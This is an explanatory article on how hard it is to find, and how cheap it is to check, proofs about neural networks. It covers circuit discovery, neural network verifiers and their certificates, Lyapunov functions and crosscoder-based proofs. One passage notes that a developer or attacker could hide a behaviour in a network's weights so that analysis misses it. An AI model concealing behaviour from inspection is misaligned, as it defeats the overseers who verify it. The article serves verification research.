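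In step 2, the short proof contains enough information to solve F. Anyone who already knows the solution can write the proof down, but finding the proof from scratch is as hard as solving F. *The Proof Analysis Problem* (2025) states the general principle that, for any proof system at least as strong as Resolution, P equals NP if one program can find proofs in the system quickly and another can read off from such a proof whether F has a solution.

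Finding short proofs also seems to be hard in more powerful systems. *Failure of Feasible Disjunction Property for k-DNF Resolution* (2020) extends the NP-hardness to a somewhat stronger version of Resolution. Earlier researchers had used cryptography to reach a similar conclusion for systems that allow general textbook reasoning about true and false statements. According to Atserias and Müller, a program that automated those systems could break the Diffie–Hellman key exchange or the RSA cipher, which protect much of the world's communication.

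Treelike Resolution is a partial exception. Its proofs must derive a line again each time they use it. A program produces this kind of proof when it splits a problem into cases and then splits the cases again. Treelike Resolution is automatable in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. But treelike proofs can be far longer than ordinary Resolution proofs, so a faster search may produce a proof that takes longer to check.

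### Trying every program

In 1973, Leonid Levin described a general method for finding any certificate that a program can check. It runs all possible programs side by side, giving longer programs less time, and passes everything they print to the checker. It stops when the checker accepts something.

The method works in rounds. In round k, every program of length ℓ bits, up to k bits, runs for 2^(k − ℓ) steps. With a suitable way of writing programs, each round takes at most about 2^k steps in total. Suppose that some program of ℓ bits finds the certificate and has it checked in t steps. The search then succeeds by the round in which 2^(k − ℓ) reaches t, after a total of roughly

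2^(ℓ+1) × t

steps. The factor 2^(ℓ+1) doesn't grow with the problem, so in theory Levin's search is as good as the best possible program, up to a constant. In practice the constant is enormous. Each additional bit in the program doubles it, and a thousand characters of code take up 8,000 bits in the usual encoding. Even if the code could be compressed to a quarter of that length, the factor would be about 2^2000.

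Levin's search needs no insight, but its running time grows exponentially with the length of the program that insight would have supplied. In the cost inequality, writing this program is part of S, the one-time effort of devising a strategy. A person who writes it in an afternoon avoids a slowdown too large for any computer to make up.

### Two ways to search for the gap table

Gross and colleagues' sub-cubic proofs use a table of gaps, which sets how far below the largest number the other numbers must be. This table shows how much the structure of a certificate matters. If each of its 16,384 entries is a number from 1 to 5, an entry carries about 2.3 bits of information and the whole table about 38,000.

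A blind search would try one complete table after another and keep the one with the best bound. There are about 2^38,000 tables, while brute force checks 2^24 inputs. The proof uses only about 6,300 of a table's entries, since the last number in a sequence can't exceed the largest, but that still leaves around 2^14,600 possibilities.

The search is much easier if the program can test each entry separately, which is nearly possible here. For each entry, the computation runs one worst-case check and, if the right answer wins, counts the sequences that the entry covers. But the check also uses the smallest gap among all entries with the same largest number and the same count of smaller numbers, so lowering one entry can make the check for a neighboring entry fail.

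A program can get around this by choosing a floor for each group of linked entries and then testing gaps at or above it. If the gaps and floors run from 1 to 5, there are 15 combinations. A single run of the sub-cubic computation takes about 2^21 FLOPs and can test one combination on every entry. The program then picks the floor that covers the most sequences in each group.

| Task | Approximate work |
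|---|---|
| Try every complete table | 2^38,000 runs of 2^21 FLOPs each |
| Brute force on the network, with no table | 2^47 FLOPs |
| Test every gap and floor from 1 to 63 | 2^32 FLOPs |
| Test gaps and floors from 1 to 5 | 2^25 FLOPs |
| Check a finished table | 2^21 FLOPs |

By this estimate, finding the table takes about 15 times as much work as checking it, and about one four-millionth as much as brute force. Testing gaps up to 63 would still take only 1/32,000 as much work as brute force. The paper's direct method is slow, presumably because it follows the definition of a gap, which refers to the network's answers on all the sequences the gap covers. Gross and colleagues expected that a faster method would be easy to write, and this estimate supports that expectation.

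Finding a certificate takes little computation when the certificate splits into parts that a checker can accept or reject one at a time. For n parts with k options each, the search then takes about n × k tests instead of k^n. For example, a combination lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 40 tries.

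Not every certificate splits like this. Wu and colleagues' verifier for group-operation networks uses all its labels together to build one idealized network with one margin, so a single correct label among many wrong ones might not improve the bound at all. Wu and colleagues got their labels by understanding the network, which raises the question of how hard it is to find that understanding automatically.

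### Finding the part of a network that does the work

Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a small subset of a network's neurons that accounts for some behavior. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard many versions of this search are. They studied networks made of plain ReLU layers, which also make up a large part of transformers. They distinguish local questions, about a network's behavior on given inputs, from global questions, about its behavior on all inputs.

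| Question | How hard it is to answer | How hard it is to check a proposed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do some u neurons or fewer reproduce the output on one input? | NP-complete | Easy: run the circuit once |
| Does removing some u neurons or fewer change the output on one input? | NP-complete | Easy: run the network once without them |
| Do some u neurons or fewer reproduce the output on every input? | Harder still, unless NP has a surprising collapse | Hard: the check covers all inputs |
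| Does the output on one input survive the removal of any k neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | Easy for a "no", with no general short certificate expected for a "yes" |
| Which neurons respond strongly to one set of inputs and not to another? | Polynomial time | Easy |

For the first two questions, finding an answer is harder than checking it unless P equals NP. The same holds for finding a small set of neurons that steers the output when a researcher replaces their values with values from another input. In the fourth row, "coNP-complete" means that the short certificates are for fragility. Any set of neurons whose removal changes the output is one, but proving robustness requires an argument that covers every set that could be removed.

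The third question is closest to what a compact proof needs, because a proof about accuracy has to cover every input. The question is whether there is a circuit whose outputs agree with the network's on all inputs. Someone who guesses the right circuit still has to prove that it works, and that can be as hard as proving that a network is safe.

To prove that the first question is hard, Adolfi and colleagues start with the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a group of people contains k who all know each other. They build a network with one input, one output, one neuron for each person, and one for each pair who know each other. A pair's neuron is active only if the circuit includes both people's neurons, and the output is active only if the circuit includes enough active pair neurons. For k = 5, a circuit of 17 neurons can produce the right output only if it consists of the input, the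 output, the neurons for five people who all know each other, and the neurons for their 10 pairs. Finding this circuit therefore amounts to solving the original problem, even though the network has only four layers and the claim concerns a single input.

Finding a nearly smallest circuit is still hard in general. Adolfi and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or get arbitrarily close to the smallest size in percentage terms.

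Finding a quasi-minimal circuit is a weaker goal, but a feasible one. Such a circuit reproduces the output on a given input and has at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it, though its other neurons may be unnecessary. Deleting neurons one at a time until the output changes is enough to find such a circuit. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular automated methods, which also delete one component at a time, find circuits of this kind. This would explain why the methods often produce useful results but leave in unnecessary parts and disagree with one another.

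*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) gives a method for finding circuits in networks of practical size. The computation it needs grows only with the square of the number of locations it compares inside the model. A polynomial-time method like this can't find the smallest circuit in every network unless P equals NP.

A certificate may not need the smallest circuit, only an explanation good enough to save computation. The whole network is a valid circuit, though a useless one. The cubic proof for the largest-number network doesn't isolate a small circuit. It splits the network into its separate routes and checks each by brute force, which still takes far less computation than running every input.

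### Are trained networks easier?

All of these results concern the worst case. Proving that a problem is NP-hard only requires constructing some hard networks, and these proofs use networks built to encode a logic puzzle. Networks are not trained for that purpose in practice, and ordinary training may give them a structure that makes good certificates easy to find.

In the search for a bad input, a ReLU node adds to the difficulty only if it is active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others. If the region is small, most nodes may never switch, which leaves fewer cases to check. The Reluplex solver splits a node into cases only when it has to. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends it to image-processing networks, reports that such splits are often unnecessary. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft and handled networks about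 ten times as large as earlier tools could.

The largest-number networks are another favorable case because one set of proof strategies worked for all 151 copies. But these networks are very small, and their task has a simple solution. Of Wu and colleagues' 100 group-operation networks, 45 did not fit the explanation.

Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far is against trained networks being easier. They point to studies in which methods for finding circuits disagree with each other or return circuits that match the network only on the test inputs. This is only moderate evidence, because a weak method can fail even on an easy network. They also mention redundancy, where a network contains several circuits that do the same job. Redundancy would make it easier to find one of them, but researchers would then have several competing explanations and no obvious way to choose.

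Trained networks can also be difficult in a way that the hardness proofs don't capture. Gross and colleagues found no brief explanation for why the small errors in the largest-number network cancel, so there may be no short proof with a tight bound to find, however efficient the search.

The worst case also matters more if someone wants a network to be hard to analyze. A developer or an attacker could hide a behavior in the weights, much as the hardness proofs encode a puzzle in them. Typical results for ordinarily trained networks would then be a poor guide to how hard that behavior is to find.

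## Verifiers that search for a proof and record it

The hardness results rule out a method that is fast on every network, but a search program can still finish quickly on many of the networks people want to use. Neural network verifiers are programs of this kind. A user supplies a network, a set of inputs and a claim about the outputs, and the verifier either finds a counterexample or reports that none exists. Nobody has to understand how the network works, so almost all of the work of finding a proof is done by computer.

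Most of these claims concern inputs that vary continuously. A typical one is local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same when each pixel of a given photo changes by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. The proof has to cover every altered photo in that range, but it guarantees nothing about other photos. In contrast, the proofs for the largest-number network covered every input the network can receive.

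### Brute force when inputs are continuous

Brute force here means Sälzer and Lange's method of solving one linear program for every on/off pattern of the ReLU nodes, since nobody can run a network on infinitely many inputs. A network with n ReLU nodes has up to 2^n patterns.

The ACAS Xu networks, prototypes for aircraft collision avoidance, have six hidden layers of 50 ReLU nodes each, and 300 nodes is far too many for this method. Many patterns match no input, but a program that goes through them one by one has to solve each pattern's linear program to find this out. Verifiers save work by using a quick estimate to rule out a huge number of patterns at once.

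### A small proof from start to finish

Take the function

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

for x between −2 and 3. This is a network with one input, two ReLU nodes and one output. It equals 0 for negative x, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. Suppose we want to prove that f is never more than 1.5.

The simplest estimate uses intervals. ReLU(x) is at most 3 and ReLU(x − 1) is at least 0, so f is at most 3. This bound is too loose because it combines the largest value of ReLU(x), which occurs at x = 3, with the smallest value of ReLU(x − 1), which occurs only when x is 1 or less.

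Straight-line bounds do better because they keep track of x. The graph of ReLU(x) bends upward, so it lies below the line that joins its two ends, (−2, 0) and (3, 3). That line is 0.6(x + 2). For ReLU(x − 1) we need a line below the graph, and a(x − 1) works for any slope a from 0 to 1. Together they give

f(x) ≤ 0.6(x + 2) − a(x − 1) = (0.6 − a)x + 1.2 + a

The right-hand side is a straight line in x, so its largest value is at one of the ends. It is 3a at x = −2 and 3 − 2a at x = 3. With a = 0 or a = 1, the limit is 3, no better than with intervals. The best choice is a = 0.6, which makes the value 1.8 at both ends.

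In a large network, a verifier must choose a slope for every node that could be either on or off, so it tunes the slopes by optimization. α,β-CROWN won the field's annual contest (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). It adjusts its slopes by gradient ascent, which repeatedly nudges each one in the direction that tightens the bound. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid limit, so an optimizer that stops early produces a looser bound but not a false one.

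In the example, no slope gets the limit below 1.8, so the verifier has to split the problem. Splitting at x = 0 is the same as treating ReLU(x) separately when it is off and when it is on:

- For x from −2 to 0, ReLU(x) is 0. Taking a = 0 gives f ≤ 0.
- For x from 0 to 3, ReLU(x) is x. Taking a = 1 gives f ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1.

Both limits are below 1.5, which proves the claim.

| Method | Cases | Proven upper limit on f |
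|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | 3 |
| Straight lines with the best slope | 1 | 1.8 |
| One split, with the best slope on each side | 2 | 1 |
| Every on/off pattern | 4 | 1 |

The certificate consists of one split and two slopes, and checking it takes one line of arithmetic per case. Finding it took two failed attempts, one with intervals and one with tuned slopes, then a choice of where to split and two more rounds of tuning.

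### Branch and bound

In branch and bound, as *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes it, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU, one that could still be either on or off, and creates a subproblem for each setting. It computes new bounds for each subproblem and splits again wherever they are too loose, repeating this until every case is settled. If it finds a counterexample in any subproblem, the claim is false.

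The cases form a tree that can grow exponentially. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) explains that verifiers tighten the bounds after each split to slow this growth. Fixing one node narrows the possible values of later nodes, and some of those then have only one possible setting, so they need no split.

The order of splits also matters, although in the example splitting on ReLU(x − 1) would have worked just as well. In a network with hundreds of nodes, many splits barely affect the claim, and splitting on one of those leaves two subproblems that are each about as hard as the original. The verifier has to predict which nodes matter, and each bad choice can double the remaining work. A finished certificate contains only the splits that the search kept, so the checker doesn't have to make these predictions.

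### Recording a contradiction at every leaf

When a verifier reports that no counterexample exists, it usually gives no evidence. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that verifiers have more than 20,000 lines of code and that researchers have repeatedly found bugs that made them declare unsafe networks safe. To provide a certificate in the sense used here, a verifier has to record why each case is impossible.

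A verifier can record a proof that a set of linear conditions has no solution by using Farkas' lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities. Whenever there is no solution, the conditions can be multiplied by suitable numbers and added up to get an obvious contradiction. The list of multipliers is called a Farkas vector.

Here is the Farkas vector for the right half of the example. Write p for ReLU(x) and q for ReLU(x − 1). A counterexample with x ≥ 0 would have to meet three conditions:

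- p − x ≤ 0, because ReLU(x) equals x here
- x − q ≤ 1, because q is at least x − 1
- −p + q ≤ −1.5, because f would have to be at least 1.5

Adding the conditions, each multiplied by 1, cancels all the variables and leaves 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false. On the left half, the conditions p ≤ 0, −q ≤ 0 and −p + q ≤ −1.5 add up to 0 ≤ −1.5, which is also false.

The lower bound q ≥ a(x − 1) is the sum of q ≥ x − 1 with weight a and q ≥ 0 with weight 1 − a. Choosing a = 1 on the right half means multiplying x − q ≤ 1 by 1 and leaving out −q ≤ 0. Tuning slopes is therefore a way of searching for Farkas multipliers.

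*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) requires a checker to confirm three things for conditions Ax ≤ b and multipliers λ: no multiplier is negative, λᵀA is zero (so that the variables cancel), and λᵀb is less than zero. These checks use multiplication and addition, while finding λ means solving a linear program. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) adds that a contradiction in d dimensions needs at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers. Its certificates use exact fractions to avoid rounding.

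*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) sorts verifiers by the kind of evidence they construct. Some produce one set of multipliers in a single pass without splitting. Others cover the input region with finitely many pieces and bound the output on each piece, or show that no combination of on/off settings is consistent with a counterexample. The small proof above uses multipliers and covers the input region with two pieces.

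### How a checker replays the search

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added this kind of record to Marabou, an existing verifier, in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. Marabou solves its linear programs with the simplex algorithm, which works by adding multiples of equations to one another. The modified version records the multiples it uses, so the Farkas vector is already available when a contradiction appears.

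The finished proof is a tree. Each inner node records a split, and each leaf holds a Farkas vector or identifies a variable whose lower limit exceeds its upper limit. The proof can also contain lemmas, which are limits the verifier derived for single neurons. For instance, if the output of a ReLU is at most 5, its input is at most 5. A Farkas vector alone can't justify that step, so the proof records the rule behind it.

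The checker then goes through the tree:

1. It confirms that the root matches the network and the claim.
2. At each split, it confirms that the branches cover both settings of a ReLU in the network, and updates the conditions for each branch.
3. It confirms that each lemma follows from a rule on an agreed list.
4. At each leaf, it combines the conditions as the Farkas vector directs and confirms the contradiction.

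The checker doesn't search or solve a linear program, and its arithmetic needs no division, which reduces rounding problems. It still has to be correct, so Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) formally verify the checker itself in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*.

Isac and colleagues tested the method on the 45 ACAS Xu networks with four claims each. Marabou proved 113 of the 180 claims, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 per proved claim. Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. Checking the proofs took about a third as long as finding them.

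Of the 113 proofs, 97 passed in full. The check failed at 77 leaves in the other 16, probably because of rounding. cvc5, a general logic solver with more reliable arithmetic, then confirmed all 77, taking under 20 seconds for each. Marabou's conclusions had been right, although some of the reasons it recorded were wrong. This suggests using a fast verifier for most of the work and a slower but more exact one to repair the few bad leaves.

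The 5.7% figure probably understates the overhead of recording. Isac and colleagues had to switch off some of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds because the recording did not yet cover them, and this may have slowed the search. The proofs also omit a simplification step that Marabou runs at the start, so users still have to trust that step. *Marabou 2.0* (2024), which describes a later version, notes that proof recording still supports only some of the verifier's features.

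### The size of the proofs

A proof tree has the same structure as the search, so a long search tends to produce a long proof. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits can be exponential in the number of nodes, and that storing the whole proof may take a lot of memory even for small networks.

Isac and colleagues addressed this in their 2025 paper on proof minimization. Marabou saves lemmas as it derives them, and the final contradictions never use many of them. The new method starts at each contradiction, traces back the lemmas it relied on and deletes the rest. This step alone removed 80% of the vectors from the average ACAS Xu proof.

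A further step uses slack in the contradictions to remove lemmas. Suppose the conditions at a leaf add up to 0 ≤ −2, and one lemma accounts for 1 of those 2 units. Without the lemma, the sum is 0 ≤ −1, which is still a contradiction, so the lemma can be removed. The method removes the lemmas with the smallest contributions first, as long as a contradiction remains.

The table gives averages for four benchmarks, before and after both steps.

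| Benchmark | ReLU nodes | Proof size (vectors) | Search time (seconds) | Checking time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 300 | 302,021 → 52,890 | 266 → 295 | 66 → 7.8 |
| Safety certificates for controllers (cersyve) | 65 to 198 | 163,592 → 51,284 | 87 → 93 | 13.8 → 2.6 |
| Image classifiers (CORA) | 1,750 | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,278 → 1,583 | 1,633 → 266 |
| Text classifiers (SafeNLP) | 128 | 55,067 → 10,119 | 14.7 → 14.9 | 5.9 → 1.0 |

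Except for the CORA networks, search times also include false claims, whereas checking times cover only proved claims. Across all six benchmarks, proofs shrank by 37% to 82% and checking time fell by roughly 30% to 88%. The paper reports extra search time of 5% to 24% for this variant, although it was lower on two of the benchmarks.

For the CORA networks, the original proofs took longer to check than to find, because larger networks have longer vectors and the checker has to work through all of them, including those the search never needed. Finding and checking a proof took an average of 2,911 seconds before minimization and 1,849 seconds after. Tracing dependencies without the slack step produced somewhat larger proofs but took less total time, 1,719 seconds, because it added almost nothing to the search time.

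Shorter proofs also let the verifier finish more often. With 16 gigabytes available, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu claims and proved 82. With dependency tracing, it proved 107 and never ran out of memory. The 29 claims it left unsettled reached the five-hour time limit.

The gap between finding and checking is smaller here than in some earlier examples. For ACAS Xu, finding takes about four times as long as checking before minimization and about 38 times as long after. The checker doesn't have to guess, but it still has to visit every leaf. These certificates take far less work than trying 2^300 patterns, but they are not short like the proofs for the largest-number network.

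A recorded proof can also speed up the search that produces it. If the contradiction at one leaf depends only on node 3 being on and node 17 being off, the verifier can skip every other case with those two settings. Isac and colleagues proposed this use of Farkas vectors in 2022, and *PICID* (2025) adopts the idea under the name proof-driven clause learning.

Some certificates take much longer to write down than to find. *Certified but Private* (2026) produces zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. A company could use one to prove something about a network while keeping its weights secret. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, with 20 nodes in each layer, producing the proof took 45.08 seconds. Ordinary computation, including calculating the bounds, took 0.01 seconds of that, and the cryptography took the rest.

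### What verifiers can prove today

Proof-recording verifiers handle much smaller networks than the best verifiers that only report a verdict. Isac and colleagues say they included every benchmark from VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, on which the proof-recording version of Marabou scales reasonably well, and there were four. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the 2025 competition had 25 benchmarks.

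The competition runs all tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each task consists of a network, a claim and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 tasks. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 claims and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

Comparing α,β-CROWN with an entry called SuperSimple gives an idea of how much splitting adds. SuperSimple looks for counterexamples and tunes slopes but never splits into cases, and it proved 544 claims. It proved 120 claims about networks that classify malware, where α,β-CROWN proved 121, but none about networks that sort photos from the CIFAR-100 dataset into 100 categories, where α,β-CROWN proved 127. Splitting doesn't account for all of the difference, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and didn't take part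 in every benchmark.

The number of weights is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. On image generators with up to 68 million weights but only five varying inputs, the best tools settled 20 of 21 tasks. On the CIFAR-100 classifiers, which have at most 3.8 million weights but 3,072 varying inputs, the best tool settled 160 of 200.

Another benchmark consists of random 3SAT puzzles turned into ReLU networks, much as in the hardness proofs. The puzzles have up to 100 variables, and half of them have no solution. The time limits averaged about 100 seconds per puzzle, and at least two tools solved all 100 puzzles. The hardness proofs still apply in the worst case, but puzzles of this size don't reach it.

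Image classifiers are harder to verify. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organizers, trained six of them with methods meant to make verification easier. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier reached the limit on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks. Those attempts produced no certificates and would take about 35 days of computing if run one after another.

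Unfinished searches also lower the bound. One of the six classifiers labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier proved that for 66.0% the label is correct and small changes to the image don't alter it. It ran out of time on another 6.6%, so the true share could be as high as 72.6%. A wider version of the same network has a proven share of 60.3%, but the verifier ran out of time on 14.3%, so the true share could be as high as 74.6%. The wider network may therefore be more robust even though its proven share is lower.

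None of the 1,982 proved claims has to come with a proof that someone else can check. Usually nobody knows the right answer in advance, and the organizers settle disagreements by asking for a valid counterexample. If a tool wrongly reports that a claim holds and no rival finds a counterexample, the tool earns full points. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, gave 94. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

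Vibecheck, in second place, solved 3,108 tasks with no wrong answers. Two people built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Writing a verifier is part of S, the one-time cost of a proof strategy, so this result suggests that S is falling quickly. But a large program written by an AI system is harder to trust, which makes a separate checker more valuable.

### Stability certificates for controllers

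Verifiers also help find a different kind of certificate, for networks that control machines. Suppose a network controls a drone, and we want to prove that the drone always settles into a steady hover. Simulating flights can't prove this, because there are infinitely many starting positions and speeds.

The usual tool is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number V to each state. V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it falls with every step. If such a function exists, the system keeps moving toward the target. The proof needs some extra conditions when it covers only part of the possible states. Finding a Lyapunov function by hand is hard for all but simple systems, so researchers train a second network as V.

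Training alone gives no guarantee, so a learner and a verifier run in a loop. The learner proposes a candidate for V, and the verifier looks for a state where V fails to decrease. If it finds one, that state goes into the training data and the learner tries again. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no such state exists.

For example, suppose a system's state consists of two numbers, x and y, and each step turns (x, y) into (1.5y, 0.3x), with the controller's effect already included. The learner searches for a function of the form V = |x| + c|y|, which four ReLU nodes can compute because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

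1. The learner starts with c = 1. The verifier finds the state (0, 1), where V is 1. The next state is (1.5, 0), where V is 1.5, so V has risen. This counterexample shows that c must be greater than 1.5.
2. The learner overshoots and tries c = 4. The verifier finds (1, 0), where V is 1. The next state is (0, 0.3), where V is 1.2. This shows that c must be less than about 3.3.
3. The learner tries c = 2. After one step, V is 1.5|y| + 0.6|x|, which is less than |x| + 2|y| everywhere except at the target (0, 0). The verifier proves this and the loop ends.

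Each counterexample rules out a whole range of candidates, so the learner needs far fewer attempts than if it had to guess blindly.

The 2025 and 2026 competitions include two benchmarks with networks of this kind. Both use networks that are tiny compared with image classifiers, but the claims to be proved are much broader. One concerns a drone that moves in two dimensions, whose controller has six inputs and 275 weights. The other, cersyve, concerns safety certificates, which mark a set of states as safe and require that the system never leaves it. Its networks have 1,000 to 4,000 weights. Kaulen and colleagues stress that a safety certificate has to hold over the whole state space, whereas most other benchmarks cover a small region around each data point.

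In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 80 drone tasks, proving 68 claims and finding 12 counterexamples, within time limits that averaged 27 seconds per task. No other tool proved any of the 68. In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team reported that a new way of shrinking subproblems cut the running time for verifying Lyapunov functions by more than half. On cersyve, the best tools proved six claims and found counterexamples to the other six.

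These figures cover only the verifier's half of the loop, and only on finished networks. The competition version of cersyve leaves out the tools that train the certificates, which include a stage guided by the verifier. The total time to find a proof is the training time plus the time for every verifier call, including those that ended in a counterexample. A call can stop as soon as it finds a bad state, but the last one has to cover the entire region.

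Someone who receives a trained Lyapunov function V still has to confirm that V falls everywhere, which for a ReLU network means running branch and bound again. A recorded proof tree lets them check the result without repeating that search. For the cersyve networks, Marabou took an average of 93 seconds to search and produce a minimized proof, and its checker confirmed the proof in 2.6 seconds. Someone who receives both the network and the proof can therefore skip the training, the failed rounds and the final search.

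## Using training to make certificates easier to find

A verifier must search for a proof about a finished network with little information besides its weights. Training is itself a very large search, and some researchers want it to do part of the proof search too. They can train a second network to describe the first, record how a network's structure develops during training, or train the network into a form that is easier to prove things about. The last approach resembles a learner-verifier loop, in which the learner adjusts its Lyapunov function until the verifier succeeds.

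### A dictionary of features

For each word fragment, or token, in a text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. A crosscoder joins the versions of this list from all the layers into one long list. It multiplies the long list by a table of weights and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to get a list of features. It then multiplies the features by a second table to rebuild the long list as closely as possible. There are many more features than numbers in the transformer's own list, but training pushes nearly all the features to zero for any given token. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something recognizable, such as a topic or a piece of grammar.

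Gross wants to turn a trained crosscoder into a proof about the transformer it describes. He told Filan that a similar dictionary for a single layer doesn't shorten a proof, because it sorts the inputs into cases at that layer but gives no information about the layers before and after. A crosscoder covers the whole network, and a prover can apply it to the whole dataset.

The proof would limit the network's average loss on a dataset, where loss measures how badly the network predicts the next token. It has four steps:

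1. The prover runs the crosscoder on every token and writes the active features and their strengths into the proof.
2. The checker rebuilds only the last layer from these features and turns the result into predictions. This gives the loss that the network would have if the crosscoder were perfect.
3. The checker rebuilds the first layer from the same features and measures how far the result is from the real input.
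4. The checker limits how much this starting error can grow on its way through the layers, and so how far the real loss can be from the loss in step 2.

The fourth step is the hard one. Doing it separately for each token would mean sending every token through the network again, which saves nothing. Gross's plan sends the features through one at a time instead, because there should be far fewer features than tokens. This works only if the combined effect of several features is close to the sum of their separate effects.

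The ReLU rule can break that assumption. Suppose one feature adds 3 to a node's total and another adds −2. The node outputs ReLU(1) = 1, but applying ReLU to each contribution separately gives 3 and 0, a sum of 3, so the error is 2. For two contributions with opposite signs, the error equals the smaller of their absolute values, and if they have the same sign, there is no error. Features therefore interfere very little if a single one dominates at each node.

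The checker compares features in pairs to limit how much they can change a node's total. Suppose 100 features are active on a token and the strongest adds 10 to the total. If the comparisons show that each of the other 99 changes the total by at most 0.05, together they change it by at most 4.95, and the node stays on. Without the comparisons, the checker would have to treat every feature as if it were the strongest, and the 99 error terms could add up to 990. Comparing triples or larger groups would give tighter limits but a longer proof. Gross regards pairs as a sensible default, and a large error for some pair shows where the explanation needs more work.

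### The length of a crosscoder proof

Let T be the number of tokens in the dataset, n the number of features and P the number of weights in the network, which is roughly the work of one pass. The transformer's list has d numbers per token, and its vocabulary has v entries. In his interview with Filan, Gross gave the length of the proof as roughly

T × d × v + n² × P

The first term is the work of rebuilding layers and turning them into predictions. The second is the work of comparing all pairs of features. Brute force takes T × P, so the proof's share of the brute-force cost is

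(d × v) / P + n² / T

The proof therefore saves computation only if n is well below the square root of T. The following table shows this comparison for a hypothetical network with 10 billion weights, d = 4,096, a vocabulary of 50,000 and a dataset of a trillion tokens.

| Features | Rebuilding and predicting | Comparing pairs | Total, relative to brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2% | 0.01% | 2% |
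| 100,000 | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| 1 million | 2% | 100% | about the same |
| 10 million | 2% | 10,000% | about 100 times as much |

A small dictionary gives a short proof but leaves more of the network's behavior unexplained, which loosens the bound. Gross told Filan that the bounds would almost certainly be useless unless the number of features came close to the number of data points. By the formula, using a billion features for a billion texts of a thousand tokens each would make the proof about a million times as long as brute force.

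Larger models might not help. Gross and Filan reasoned that n² should be comparable to the number of weights for a moderately sized dictionary, and that developers scale training data roughly in proportion to the number of weights. In that case n² / T stays about constant as models grow. Gross acknowledged that the crosscoder might save no computation over brute force, and said this would be at least slightly embarrassing for the approach.

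None of this includes the work of finding the proof. A crosscoder reads from and writes to every layer, so if the imaginary network has 32 layers of width 4,096, a crosscoder with 100,000 features has about 26 billion weights (2 × 32 × 4,096 × 100,000), more than the network itself. But it might need much less training data. Filan noted that such dictionaries train on far less data than the original models did. Gross guessed that this is because they learn to match the internal values of a model that already works, which give them more information per example than plain text does.

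If a billion tokens are enough, training takes about 9 × 10^19 operations, because each token requires one pass through the network plus roughly three times the work of running the crosscoder once. This is about 1% of the 10^22 operations that brute force needs on the full dataset. Training therefore takes far less work than step 1, which sends all trillion tokens through both the network and the first half of the crosscoder and takes about 2.3 times as much work as brute force.

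The proof is valid for any features the prover writes down, since bad features only loosen the bound. In principle, a smaller program could guess the features without running the network. The guesses would have to be very accurate, because even the crosscoder's own features give errors too large for a meaningful bound.

### Advice recorded during training

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to start looking for structure while the network is still learning. Michael Winer described the plan for ARC in June 2026. A program would monitor training, detect structure as it enters the weights, and turn that structure into advice for a second program, the estimator. The estimator would use the weights and the advice to estimate something about the network's behavior, such as how often it will cause a catastrophe. Developers would then train the network to lower the estimate.

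In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), the goal is for the estimator to be at least as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Averaging the network's outputs on 1/ε² random inputs gives a squared error of about ε² times the variance of the outputs. With ε = 0.01, for instance, the estimator would have to match the accuracy of a test on 10,000 inputs, using about as much computation as 10,000 runs of the network.

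The estimator also has to derive its answer from the network's structure instead of assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. In ARC's example, a network takes a string of bits and returns a number. The advice suggests an average output of 0, but the estimator tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. ARC's estimator would add only the 100 known outputs to its total and return 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, unless the advice gave it a reason to expect 1 on other inputs.

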